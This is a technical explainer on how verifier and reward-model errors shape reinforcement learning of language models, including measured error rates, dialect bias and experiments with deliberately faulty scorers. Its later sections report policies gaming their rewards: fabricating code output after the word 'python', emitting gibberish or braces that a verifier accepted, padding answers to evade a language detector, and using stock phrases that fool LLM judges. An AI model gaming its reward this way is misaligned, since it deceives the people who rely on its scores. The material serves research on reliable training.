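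Suppose that 60% of the answers to a question are wrong and the scorer always rejects them. The correct answers are fractions (24% of all answers), percentages (12%) and decimals (4%), which the scorer accepts 95%, 95% and 60% of the time. The average reward is 0.366, so decimals have an advantage of +0.234 and training reinforces them. Their share still falls relative to that of fractions, which have both a larger advantage and a larger share. If the three formats kept their relative proportions, the average reward would pass 0.6 once accuracy reached about 66%, and training would then suppress decimals. At 80% accuracy, the average would be 0.732 and decimals would have an advantage of −0.132.

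Now suppose that every answer is correct, so the model has nothing left to learn. The three formats make up 60%, 30% and 10% of the answers, and the average reward is 0.915.

| | Fractions | Percentages | Decimals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share before training | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Acceptance rate | 95% | 95% | 60% |
| Advantage before normalization | +0.035 | +0.035 | −0.315 |
| Share at the KL-regularized optimum, β = 1 | 61.8% | 30.9% | 7.3% |
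| Share at the KL-regularized optimum, β = 0.1 | 66.4% | 33.2% | 0.3% |

The last two rows come from multiplying each starting share by $e^{s_i/\beta}$ and rescaling. At a β of 0.1, the optimum has almost no decimals. The average reward rises from 0.915 to 0.949 while accuracy stays at 100%, so the entire gain comes from giving up a correct format.

If the scorer had accepted only 60% of the answers in every format, the optimum would have kept the original shares of 60%, 30% and 10%. That scorer makes more errors than the one in the table and has a lower J, but it preserves more variety. Decimals disappear because the acceptance rates differ by 35 points.

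### Coin tosses and fixed rejections

Two kinds of scorer can have a 60% acceptance rate. An LLM judge whose verdicts vary from call to call might accept any decimal with probability 0.6. A parser might instead accept the same 60% of decimals every time and reject the rest, perhaps because they end in a zero. The table assumes random errors like the judge's.

The parser gives accepted decimals the same score as accepted fractions, so the optimal policy removes only the rejected decimals. The share of decimals then falls from 10% to about 6.6% at a β of 0.1 and stays near 6.6% at any smaller β.

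The parser's errors have milder effects only if the policy can learn which decimals pass. If the cause of rejection is too obscure to learn, the policy can only make decimals more or less common overall, and the result moves towards the one in the table.

### Why a high J can hide the loss

The scorer in the example looks good by the usual measure. If it rejects every wrong answer, its J is 0.915 at the start of training and rises towards 0.95 as decimals disappear. To a developer tracking J, the scorer would seem to improve.

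A scorer with a high J can also accept one class of wrong answers more often than correct ones. Suppose 1% of wrong answers share a feature that makes the scorer accept them 97% of the time, while it rejects all other wrong answers and accepts 95% of correct ones. Its J is about 0.94. But the wrong answers with this feature have a higher expected reward than any correct class, so the simple model predicts that they will eventually dominate the outputs if training lasts long enough. Experiments that plant such errors show how often this happens in practice.

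*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the problem more generally. With random errors, the average update points in the same direction as it would with a perfect verifier. If the errors also depend on features such as style, the update gains an extra term, the covariance between the verifier's errors and the direction in which each output pushes the policy. In the example above, this term makes decimals less likely.

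They tested a version of this with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Their simulated verifier accepted 20% of wrong answers in all formats. It rejected 5% of correct answers in low-risk formats and 45% in high-risk formats, such as decimals or answers without the expected box. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks fell from 20.3% to 17.6%, and pass@8 fell from 39.7% to 35.4%. A theory based on J alone would predict slower learning rather than a decline, because J was positive for both groups of formats, at 0.75 and 0.35.

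This is a warning against relying on J, but it does not isolate the effect on formats because the results measure accuracy, not format shares. Two runs with corrections for noise reached 31.2% and 31.9% accuracy. Those runs also left out GRPO's usual normalization within each group, so the noise may not account for the whole difference.

### Rare classes in small groups

The formulas so far describe averages over many outputs, while a training step sees only a few. If a class makes up 2% of answers, the probability that a group of eight contains at least one example is

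$$1 - 0.98^8 \approx 0.15.$$

Rad and colleagues went through their training problems twice. On the same schedule, if one type of output made up a fixed 2% of all outputs, about 72% of prompts would never produce an example of it. A developer would need groups of about 150 outputs to have a 95% chance of seeing one.

False negatives reduce these chances further. At an acceptance rate of 60%, only about 9% of groups of eight contain an accepted example. Rarity concentrates the reinforcement in a few large steps that a short run can easily miss, although rarity alone doesn't make the average update reduce the class's probability.

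GRPO gets no signal from a group whose rewards are all equal, and this can happen even when the group contains an output from the rare class. On a hard problem, that output may be the only correct answer in the group. If the scorer rejects it, all eight rewards are 0 and the policy learns nothing from the correct answer.

On an easy problem, the same error creates a training signal where there should be none. Suppose all eight answers are correct and one is a decimal. A perfect scorer gives all eight the same reward, so the policy doesn't change. If the scorer rejects the decimal, that answer gets an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven get +0.38. Once a policy has mastered a prompt, it can learn only from the scorer's mistakes on that prompt. Gupta and Joshi note that DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards groups with uniform rewards. This saves computation, but DAPO would keep the group with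 the rejected decimal because its rewards differ.

Uniform groups, in which every answer gets the same reward, may also explain a result that Gupta and Joshi report from Plesner and colleagues. Reversing all the rewards in up to 15% of groups kept the best validation reward within 2 points of the clean run, whereas flipping 10% of individual rewards lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. If all eight answers in a group are wrong, reversing the whole group gives each a reward of 1 and produces no update, while flipping a single reward gives one wrong answer an advantage of +2.65.

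### Task classes

A scorer can also be less reliable on some kinds of prompt than on others. Suppose it accepts 95% of correct answers in English and 60% of correct answers in Swahili, and rejects every wrong answer. The consequences depend on whether the prompt lets the model choose the language.

If a prompt allows either language, English and Swahili are competing output classes, and Swahili answers have a negative expected advantage once the average reward passes 0.6, just as decimals did. But if the prompt requires Swahili, every acceptable answer has the same acceptance rate, so the false negatives don't favour one correct answer over another. The average reward on that prompt can't exceed 0.6, so correct answers never have a negative expected advantage.

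Random rejections weaken learning. By the J/σ formula, the signal on Swahili prompts is about three quarters as strong as on English ones when the policy is right 20% of the time, and less than two fifths as strong when it is right 95% of the time. The rejections also continue after every answer is correct. Their effects cancel on average, but each rejection moves the policy a little, so chance can still change the mix of answers.

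A scorer can misdirect learning if its J is negative on one task class. A scorer with a J of 0.9 on 95% of prompts and −0.2 on the rest has an average J of about 0.85, but on the remaining 5% it is more likely to reward a wrong answer than a correct one. Whether the policy gets worse on those prompts depends partly on what it learns from the others, because it uses the same parameters for all of them.

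Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Lv and colleagues that shows how strong this sharing can be. With rewards reversed on 40% of questions, Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Clean training brought it to 75.9%. The correct rewards on most questions outweighed the reversed rewards on the others. Llama-3.1-8B, however, collapsed when rewards were reversed on only 30% of questions. Neither result shows what would happen if all the reversed questions belonged to one task class, such as geometry, where correct rewards on other topics might help less.

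Sharing can also spread damage to tasks that the scorer never graded. In the experiment mentioned earlier, where the ARC-Challenge score fell, Cai and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on mathematics and tested it on other subjects. With clean rewards, its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, was 61.1, close to the original 60.7. With noisy rewards, it fell to 50.0, and the score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, fell from 55.0 to 33.9. The result with clean rewards shows that mathematics training itself was not the cause.

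## Measured error rates of scorers, by output type

The examples so far assumed acceptance rates, such as 95% for fractions and 60% for decimals, but for a real scorer someone has to measure them. An auditor gives the scorer outputs of known quality and counts its mistakes on each class of output. It is difficult to establish which outputs are good without relying on another scorer that also makes mistakes.

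### Rewriting correct answers

*Where the Verifier Fails*, by the independent researcher Esther Xin, avoids this problem by constructing the outputs. A program takes 4,990 reference answers to mathematics problems and applies 43 kinds of rewrite, in 14 categories such as whitespace, square roots and sets. The verifier makes a false negative error when it rejects a rewrite that preserves the meaning, such as adding a full stop after 1/2, and a false positive error when it accepts one that changes the meaning, such as shifting a number by one.

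Some verifiers are designed to read only a bare answer, without a unit or the words "The answer is". Xin therefore lists the categories each verifier is supposed to handle and counts errors only within them. The audit also separates rejections from crashes and from runs longer than five seconds. Otherwise a verifier that crashed on every wrong answer would appear to have a false positive rate of zero.

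Xin collected 307,420 verdicts from four verifiers. Two are configurations of Math-Verify, a Hugging Face library. The default reads LaTeX, the typesetting code in which models usually write mathematics, and the other reads plain expressions. The third verifier is a string normalizer from DeepSeekMath, and the fourth is a cascade that compares strings, then numbers, then symbolic expressions in SymPy. The table shows the percentage of meaning-preserving rewrites each verifier accepted. A perfect verifier would score 100% throughout.

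| Verifier | Accepted, within its scope | Returned a verdict, within its scope | Accepted, all 31,266 variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| String normalizer | 95.2% | 100% | 87.0% |
| SymPy cascade | 87.3% | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX | 79.9% | 100% | 79.9% |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions | 53.8% | 100% | 41.7% |

The figures from 53.8% to 95.2% are based on different numbers of variants, from 22,953 to 31,266, because the scopes differ, although Xin describes the range as a spread on identical inputs. The last column adds back the out-of-scope results, which Xin reports separately. On the same variants, the string normalizer no longer scores highest because it rejects every rewritten set and every unreduced fraction. The two Math-Verify configurations disagree on 49.9% of the variants, so the library's name alone does not identify the scorer.

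The cascade was right every time it returned a verdict. Its only failures were crashes, and it crashed on all 634 sets and all 2,062 unreduced fractions. If a training run treats a crash as a reward of zero, the policy gets the same signal as from a rejection.

### Errors by category

Whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the in-scope failures of Math-Verify's default configuration. It accepts 1/2 written in LaTeX but rejects it when a full stop or a line break follows. Xin concludes that the main problem is cleaning up text rather than parsing difficult mathematics.

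That share partly reflects the design of the test, since about half of all variants were whitespace and punctuation rewrites. The default configuration rejected 37.2% of those rewrites and 37.5% of the rewritten sets, but sets caused only 3.8% of the failures because few variants were sets. The 37.5% rejection rate is the figure needed to predict how training would affect answers written as sets. The string normalizer's rejection rate was also higher in some categories than overall. It rejected only 4.4% of whitespace variants, but 25.4% of the rewrites in its fraction-and-decimal category and 35.1% of those with square roots.

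Each rate comes with a 95% Wilson interval, a range of plausible values for the true rate. With $n$ tests, an observed error rate $p$ and $z = 1.96$, the interval is

$$\frac{p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

The error rate is between 36.5% and 38.0% for whitespace and between 33.9% and 41.4% for sets. The formula also gives a range when no errors are observed. In one category, the verifiers rejected none of 573 variants, so the true error rate could be as high as 0.7%. With no rejections in only 20 tests, the upper limit would be 16%.

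The formula assumes independent tests, but answers to the same prompt are not independent. Gupta and Joshi cite another study by Xin in which verifier failures within groups of eight sampled answers had a correlation of 0.53. By the standard correction, eight such answers carry about as much information as $8/(1 + 7 \times 0.53) \approx 1.7$ independent ones, so an interval that treats them as eight independent answers is far too narrow.

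The audit also found that the cascade wrongly accepts off-by-one answers when the reference answer is 10,000 or more. It accepted all 206 of these, but none of the 1,081 off-by-one answers to problems with smaller reference answers. The cascade treats two numbers as equal if they differ by no more than one part in 10,000, so 10,001 passes for 10,000. The average false positive rate of 16.0% combines a rate of 0% below the threshold with a rate of 100% at or above it. The policy cannot choose the size of the reference answer, so this error affects a class of tasks, those with large answers, rather than a class of outputs.

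Xin worked alone, tested only open-source verifiers and ran no training. About 2,000 of the reference answers were synthetic, because sets and intervals make up only 0.1% of the real ones. Without the synthetic answers, acceptance ranged from 57.5% to 88.3%. Models don't produce the rewrites equally often, so these figures don't measure how often verifiers would accept a policy's own correct answers.

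### Correct answers that models write

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured that rate in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. They sampled 1,000 problems from each of four mathematics training sets and had language models answer them. OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled the answers as correct or incorrect. Two people checked 1,000 of the labels, including some on science questions, and agreed closely with GPT-4o. The table gives each verifier's recall, the share of correct answers it accepts, for answers written by a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model.

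| Rule-based verifier | Recall on the four mathematics sets | Recall on general science |
|---|---|---|
| VERL | 78–92% | 35% |
| Qwen-Math | 86–95% | 58% |
| Math-Verify | 88–95% | 47% |

At least 98% of the answers that each verifier accepted were correct. But on the science set, which also covers subjects such as finance, two of the three verifiers rejected more than half of the correct answers. In one mathematics example, a verifier rejected 45° when the reference answer was π/4. A rule that always rejects degrees accepts none of the correct answers written that way, and this can't be seen from average recall.

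Recall was lower for answers from stronger models. Huang and colleagues attribute this to complex problems that only the stronger models solve and whose answers the rules misjudge. Gupta and Joshi report a much steeper pattern from *Variation in Verification*, where the verifier rejected 49.0% of correct answers on the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% on the easiest. That verifier was a language model without access to a reference answer, so the figures don't apply to rule-based checkers.

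### Why 38.5% is not a false negative rate

In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model write four answers to each of more than 250,000 mathematics problems. Prime Verifier, a rule-based checker, rejected 226,000 answers that had the required format. Two other language models graded these again, and both judged 87,000 of them correct, or 38.5%. In a manual check of 200 of the 87,000, only one was wrong. The 38.5% is the share of rejected answers that were judged correct, but it is often reported as the false negative rate of rule-based verifiers, for example in a diagram by Cai and colleagues. The false negative rate is the share of correct answers that a verifier rejects.

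So 38.5% is the share of rejected answers that were correct. The false negative rate is the share of correct answers that the verifier rejected, and it has a different denominator:

$$\text{false negative rate} = \frac{\text{correct and rejected}}{\text{correct and rejected} + \text{correct and accepted}}.$$

There were at least a million answers in total. If, say, 700,000 of them were correct and accepted, the false negative rate would be 87,000/787,000, or about 11%. That would be close to the 10.4% that Gupta and Joshi give for a rule-based checker on MATH-500.

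The share of mistaken rejections also depends on how good the model is. If a model has accuracy $a$ and the verifier has a false negative rate $f$ and no false positives, the share is

$$\frac{af}{af + (1-a)}.$$

When $f$ is 10%, the share is 9% for a model with 50% accuracy, 38.5% for one with 86% and 47% for one with 90%. The verifier is the same in all three cases, but a more accurate model produces fewer wrong answers for it to reject. Putting 38.5% into the formula for J would therefore make the verifier look much worse than it is.

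Cai and colleagues describe a way to estimate, during training, the share of correct answers that a verifier rejects. They send a random sample of the rejected answers to a small language model, scale up the number it overturns to cover all rejections, and treat every accepted answer as correct. If a verifier accepts 600 of 1,000 answers and the small model overturns 6 of 40 sampled rejections, this implies 60 false negatives among 660 correct answers. The false negative rate is then 9%, although 15% of the rejections were mistaken.

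The *TinyV* figure is still useful for identifying the causes of mistaken rejections. The most common was ordinary language in the answer or the reference, followed by differences in formatting, such as a missing space, and then differences in notation, such as writing one answer as an interval and the other as an inequality.

### Unit tests and LLM judges

Programs that test code tend to err by accepting wrong programs, because a test suite tries only some of the possible inputs. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding by Liu, Xia and colleagues that adding 80 times as many tests to HumanEval, a set of programming problems, lowered models' measured pass@k by up to 19.3–28.9%. On MBPP, another problem set, the original tests accept 15.3% of a base model's programs that extended tests reject. Inspection showed that only about half of these programs were wrong, so the extended tests also had errors.

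The survey cites a search for patches to SWE-bench Verified tasks, which are bugs in real software projects, that are known to be wrong but pass the tests. An attacker that could try repeatedly found such a patch for 28.5% of the sampled tasks, and a single attempt was enough for 18.4%. These figures measure how many tasks have an exploitable weakness, not how often an ordinary wrong patch passes, but they suggest how many weaknesses a policy could find if it searched.

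LLM judges also often accept wrong answers. The survey reports that a language model used as a verifier on MATH-500 accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. Its J is about 0.50, compared with about 0.90 for the rule-based checker on the same benchmark. Judges can do far worse on outputs that contain no answer. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* reports that Llama-3-70B accepted single symbols and stock opening phrases 80.6% of the time on average, compared with 14.6% for GPT-4o.

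Huang and colleagues tested verifiers with 13 kinds of fake answers to 471 problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B accepted 61.6% of the fakes that used a pattern they call "answer explanation". Size alone doesn't explain the differences, since the 72-billion-parameter mathematics model accepted 37.8% and the general model of the same size accepted none. A 3-billion-parameter verifier called xVerify, which gives a verdict without written reasoning, accepted at most 1.1% across six main types of fake. Fine-tuning another small verifier on grading made it more accurate on ordinary answers, but its false positive rate on misleading opening phrases rose from 21.7% to 35.0%.

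Neural scorers can also be too strict. Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics, accepted 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. A scorer's type is thus a poor guide to its errors. According to the survey, whether a scorer is too lenient or too strict depends on what it checks and who built it.

### Reward models and dialect

General requests have no reference answer to check a reward model's score against, so an auditor changes one property of a text, keeps the content the same and compares the scores. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, did this for African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. They took 1,843 prompts from the RewardBench benchmark, each paired with a preferred and a rejected answer, and used rule-based programs to translate the prompts and answers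 into African American Language. They then scored both versions with 17 reward models.

Every reward model picked the preferred answer less often when the whole exchange was in African American Language. Accuracy fell by 4 percentage points on average and by up to 7, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 models.

Mire and colleagues compared scores for the same answer in two dialects. They report Cohen's d, the average difference in score relative to how much the scores vary, for which 0.8 conventionally counts as large. All 17 models gave the mainstream version higher average scores, with values from 0.44 to 1.03. The models also gave mainstream answers higher average scores when the prompts were written in African American Language, with values from 0.34 to 0.85.

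The result was much less clear with 2,365 pairs of texts in which people had written both versions. Six models scored mainstream English higher, nine scored African American Language higher, and two showed no significant difference. This is possibly because the translation programs produce unnatural text. In an earlier study, speakers of the dialect rated one set of rules at only 3.01 out of 5 for naturalness, and a reward model that gives odd spelling lower scores would show the same gap as one that gives the dialect lower scores. But the human-written texts came mostly from social media and had no prompts, so they were a poor match for what reward models normally score. The audit is good evidence of a penalty on the machine-translated text but weaker evidence of a penalty on the dialect as people write it. Testing the models on human-written answers to real prompts would show whether they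 penalise the dialect itself or the unnatural text.

These effect sizes can't predict how much training would suppress a dialect, because the formula for the KL-regularized optimum uses the gap in reward points divided by β. A later audit could report the gap in reward points.

Style affects other scorers too. Mire and colleagues cite earlier work that found reward models were biased against expressions of uncertainty and influenced by length. Gupta and Joshi describe a policy trained against a process reward model, which grades individual reasoning steps. Rephrasing the policy's answers removed 43% of its gain in reward.

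### Why an audit goes out of date

An overall error rate averages over output classes in proportion to their frequency, and training changes those frequencies. This is why J rose in the earlier example as decimals disappeared. The false positive rate can change much more. For the scorer that accepts 97% of wrong answers with a rare feature, it rises from about 1% to 48.5% once half of the wrong answers have the feature.

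Acceptance rates for separate classes are more stable, since they change only if the outputs within a class change. But an audit covers only the classes its designer thought of, and a policy may start producing new ones.

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a small verifier and used it to recheck answers that a rule-based verifier had rejected. On fixed outputs for one of the mathematics sets, the combined verifier had a recall of 97.3%, and 98.3% of the answers it accepted were correct. They then trained a policy with the combined verifier and, at each checkpoint, compared the training rewards with rewards based on GPT-4o's judgments of 1,000 training questions. The two stayed close for about 450 iterations. After that, the training reward rose sharply while the GPT-4o reward fell steeply. The policy had started to answer with a single brace or long strings of gibberish. In a similar run with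 xVerify, the gap between the two rewards never exceeded 0.004.

Gupta and Joshi write in their survey that nobody has directly measured, during reinforcement learning, how far fixed audits underestimate exploitable false positives. Huang and colleagues' comparison comes close for one verifier, but it relies on GPT-4o to judge some very strange answers. The survey also reports that, with medical rubrics, the share of newly credited rubric items that were wrong rose from 39% to 65% during training under a weak judge, while a strong judge showed no such trend. *Variation in Verification* compared generators without any training and found that the share of wrong answers a verifier rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the generators became stronger.

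The evidence that false negatives become more common is weaker. Xu and colleagues found that, by the end of training, 46.7% of prompts in one run and 50.5% in another had produced at least one correct answer that the verifier rejected. They suggest that the policy was exploring more formats. But these percentages are cumulative, so they can rise even if the error rate stays constant. Their comparison at single steps is more informative. Early in training, the verifier found no correct answer for 50% of prompts, compared with 35% when language models regraded the answers. The gap between the two methods in how many prompts gave a usable training signal narrowed later.

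### What to report about a scorer

Gupta and Joshi propose a reporting protocol that would make such changes visible.

| Subject | What to report |
|---|---|
| Verifier | Name, version, settings for extracting answers, and coverage; what unit it grades and any limit on its output; the grader used for the final evaluation, named separately |
| Verifier errors | False positive and false negative rates (or J and its margin of error), measured on answers sampled from the policy both when training begins and when it finishes; the structure of the errors; adversarial tests of model-based verifiers; the rate of invalid responses |
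| Training | A trusted reward alongside the training reward; the final and the best checkpoint; pass@k as well as pass@1; several seeds or the variance; no reliance on entropy (the randomness of the policy's outputs) as a sign of health |
| Evaluation | More than one model family; comparison runs with random rewards and with rewards for format alone; benchmarks newer than the model and a test for leaked questions; results by problem and by category |
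| Rewards without an answer key | The accuracy of the rewards, not only of the labels behind them |
| Data and release | Checked reference answers; training examples from other models filtered by true reward; published verdicts and code |

The row on rewards without an answer key covers methods such as using the policy's most common answer as the label. In one study that the survey cites, only 37% of these labels were correct at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were correct. The rewards were more accurate because, when the majority answer is wrong, most wrong answers differ from it and correctly receive no reward.

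The protocol calls for evaluation results by category but not for the verifier's errors by output class, which are needed to predict narrowing. Measuring these errors on the policy's own outputs takes many samples when a class is rare. Estimating an acceptance rate near 60% to within 5 points takes about 370 independent correct answers from the class. If the class makes up 2% of correct answers, this requires collecting and checking about 18,500 correct answers in total. Rewriting common answers into the rare format, as Xin did, supplies the same number of test cases with almost no effort. One can then check on a smaller sample of real outputs whether the policy writes that format in the same way.

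## Training experiments with deliberately faulty scorers

An audit measures a scorer's errors on a fixed set of outputs, but a policy's outputs change during training. Researchers test how errors affect training by taking a scorer that is almost always right, adding an error that follows a known rule, and training a policy on the faulty reward. Throughout training, they use the original scorer to record the true reward, which the policy never receives.

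### Planted errors in an arithmetic task

Egashira and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check the answers exactly and keep generating new problems, so the models never saw a problem twice. They trained with DAPO for up to 500 steps, with 64 problems per step and four answers per problem. They chose a difficulty at which both models began with about 20% of answers correct and reached about 90% when trained with a perfect verifier.

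Two of the planted errors depend on `\[`, the LaTeX code that opens a displayed formula. The table gives each trained model's accuracy (%) on 500 new problems, with 16 answers per problem.

| What the faulty verifier does | Qwen3 pass@1 | Qwen3 pass@16 | OLMo3 pass@1 | OLMo3 pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6 | 86.2 | 16.2 | 75.8 |
| Makes no errors | 85.6 | 91.0 | 93.5 | 96.2 |
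| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1 | 89.4 | 80.0 | 87.0 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 89.2 | 87.4 | 92.8 |
| Rejects correct answers with `\[` | 85.2 | 88.8 | 93.0 | 95.2 |
| Rejects correct answers without `\[` | 85.1 | 90.2 | 84.6 | 90.0 |
| Accepts numbers within 10% of the answer | 69.2 | 87.4 | 54.3 | 70.4 |
| Accepts anything with "Certainly" | 64.3 | 90.0 | 54.3 | 82.6 |
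| Accepts anything with "python" | 0.6 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 21.2 |

Egashira and colleagues sort the training curves into three patterns. In a delay, the true reward rises more slowly than with a perfect verifier but ends at a similar level. In a plateau, it rises and then levels off well below that level. In a collapse, it eventually falls, often to almost zero. Random errors and false negatives caused delays, while the false positives in the last three rows caused plateaus or collapse. The patterns held across three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter OLMo3 model.

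In some of these runs, the verifier's errors may have done more than delay learning. When the verifier randomly rejected half of OLMo3's correct answers, the model finished 13.5 points below the clean run, and it is unknown whether more training steps would have closed the gap.

Even the clean run worked partly by concentrating probability. Lowering the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.6, which shifts probability towards the most likely tokens, raised the untrained Qwen3 model's score from 20.6% to 53.3%, half the gain that training produced. At the lower temperature, the untrained model's pass@16 was 93.8%, higher than that of any trained Qwen3 model in the table.

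### Healthy accuracy after a format has gone

Egashira and colleagues chose `\[` because it was the most common formatting pattern in training with a perfect verifier. When the verifier rejected correct answers that contained it, the policy first unlearned the format and then learned arithmetic from the answers that could still earn a reward. Final accuracy was within half a point of the clean run for both models, so the accuracy curve alone would show only a slow start and then a full recovery.

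The verifier's false negative rate equals the share of correct answers that use `\[`, because the verifier rejects all of those and no other correct answers. Egashira and colleagues tracked this rate during training, but they give no final percentage in the text and only describe the unlearning in words. They also report no test of whether the trained models could still write displayed formulas on request, so the models may have lost only the habit of writing them.

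For Qwen3, pass@16 was 2.2 points lower than in the clean run, and for OLMo3 it was 1.0 point lower, but differences this small may be due to chance. A correct answer also counts toward pass@16 whatever its format, so the metric can't replace counting formats.

A more extreme verifier gave no reward to any answer that langdetect, an open-source language detector, classified as English. The problems were in English, so at first the verifier rejected nearly every correct answer. Qwen3 then learned to answer in Chinese, and the verifier's false negative rate dropped quickly as accuracy began to rise. The effect again looked like a delay in learning. The model's arithmetic improved, but it had largely stopped answering English questions in English, which most users would consider a serious fault.

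OLMo3 evaded the detector in another way, by inserting repetitive English words into its answers, which langdetect then no longer classified as English. The false negative rate fell here too, although the model was still writing in English. A falling rate therefore shows only that the outputs the detector recognises have become rare, and someone has to read a sample to learn what replaced them.

Both policies could escape because each prompt allowed other kinds of answer. If a verifier rejects every answer to one kind of problem, no alternative earns a reward. Egashira and colleagues point out that training on that kind of problem can at best plateau.

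### "Certainly" and "python"

With a keyword error, the scorer gives a reward of 1 to any output that contains a chosen word, whether or not the output is correct. The reward is the same for "certainly" and "python", yet Qwen3 ended at 64.3% accuracy with "certainly" and 0.6% with "python".

When the rewarded word was "Certainly", the models opened with it and then worked through the problem, mostly correctly. Once nearly every output contained the word, nearly every reward was 1, so the advantages were zero and learning stopped. The models kept the skill they had gained by then. Qwen3 solved 90.0% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts (pass@16), close to the clean run's 91.0%, but it solved them less reliably.

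When the word "python" was rewarded, the models replaced a working method with a useless one. They learned to write a short program and then make up its output, because nothing in the training set-up ran the code. For the sum given above, one such answer was −33.054, when the correct result is 79.637.

Near-misses caused a plateau for a similar reason to "Certainly". By about step 50 the policy had learned to get close, so the verifier was accepting almost every wrong answer and there was little left to learn from. Egashira and colleagues then cut the accepted interval in half, so that the verifier accepted near-misses only above the correct answer or only below it. This verifier makes strictly fewer errors on any given set of outputs, but the policies trained on it did worse, especially OLMo3, probably because a one-sided reward teaches the policy to overestimate or underestimate.

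### Which triggers spread

To explain the difference between the keywords, Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's conditional advantage. Let $S_t$ be the set of sampled outputs that contain trigger $t$, and let $A^*(y)$ be the advantage that output $y$ would have under a perfect verifier. Then

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y).$$

The value is positive if outputs with the trigger are correct more often than other answers to the same problems, and negative if less often. They treat the trigger's initial frequency as a separate factor and do not combine the two into one score.

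They tested this on OLMo3 with three-word phrases. From 10,240 answers by the untrained model, they selected phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of outputs, then trained about 60 policies, each with a different phrase as the trigger for false positives. These four illustrate the pattern:

| Trigger phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
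| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

Phrases associated with correct work led to plateaus whether they were common or rare, because they spread along with the correct answers. For phrases associated with mistakes, the outcome depended on how common the phrase was. "Let me verify" mostly vanished, and the policy learned arithmetic normally. "Reason step by" took over, and the policy ended up repeating the prompt's instructions without answering.

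Competition between equally rewarded classes, described earlier for a correct scorer, may explain this. A wrong output with the trigger and a correct output without it both earn 1, so the more common of the two should grow faster. OLMo3 began with about 16% correct answers. A trigger that starts at 5.9% is much rarer than those answers, but one that starts at 12.8% is nearly as common and can earn the reward on every problem. Egashira and colleagues did not test this explanation, but two of their other results fit it. When the verifier rewarded "python" only half of the time, a wrong output with the word earned less on average than a correct answer, and the policy did not exploit the error. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so the error had no effect on it.

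The researchers also replaced the faulty verifier with the perfect one at regular intervals. With the perfect verifier in one step out of ten, most runs that would have plateaued were only delayed, but preventing the "python" collapse required it in one step out of two. Accuracy recovered, but the outputs did not regain their original variety. In most of these runs, the faulty verifier's false positive rate still rose to 1 because the policy kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

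### Two corrections for a noisy reward

Cai and colleagues leave the verifier alone and change what the policy learns from it. Call the false positive rate $\rho_0$ and the false negative rate $\rho_1$. Their backward correction replaces the observed reward $\tilde r$ with

$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - \rho_0}{1 - \rho_0 - \rho_1}.$$

With $\rho_0 = 0.1$ and $\rho_1 = 0.2$, an accepted answer gets a corrected reward of 9/7 and a rejected one gets −1/7. The verifier accepts correct answers 80% of the time, so their corrected rewards average 1. It accepts wrong answers 10% of the time, so theirs average 0. The corrected reward is therefore right on average, but each reward is still noisy, and the noise grows as the denominator, $1 - \rho_0 - \rho_1$, shrinks.

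The forward correction needs only the false negative rate, $\rho_1$. It multiplies each output's contribution to the policy update by $\rho_1$ (+0.2 in the example) if the verifier accepts the output and by $\rho_1 - 1$ (−0.8) if the verifier rejects it. The multiplier then averages 0 for correct answers and −0.7 for wrong ones. The policy learns by making wrong answers less likely, which shifts their probability to correct answers.

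Ordinary GRPO would cancel both corrections, because each one only shifts and rescales a reward with two possible values, and GRPO's normalization undoes both changes. Cai and colleagues therefore left the normalization out of their corrected runs, which makes the comparison with uncorrected runs harder to interpret. Egashira and colleagues describe the correction as effectively a change in learning rate. Training on uncorrected rewards without the normalization, at several learning rates, would show how much of the benefit comes from the correction.

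When the errors depend on format, neither correction removes the pressure against formats the verifier rejects more often. In the format-dependent test described earlier, the verifier rejected 5% of correct answers in low-risk formats and 45% in high-risk ones. If each kind makes up half of the correct answers, the overall rejection rate is 25%. Using that rate, the forward correction gives correct low-risk answers an average weight of +0.20 and correct high-risk answers −0.20. The gap of 0.40 equals the original gap in acceptance rates, because subtracting the same number from every reward doesn't change the differences between them. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that their formulas correct only an average rate in this situation. The higher accuracy of the corrected runs therefore doesn't show that they kept the high-risk formats.

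The loss of general ability mentioned earlier comes from a separate experiment with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and Cai and colleagues do not describe the noise in that experiment as format-dependent. Besides the drops already given for three benchmarks, the model's score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 28.4% to 19.4%. Guessing among GPQA's four options would score about 25%, so the model may have lost some ability to answer in the expected form as well as some knowledge. With either correction, the model scored no more than 0.1 points below the original model on any of the four benchmarks.

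### Rechecking rejected answers

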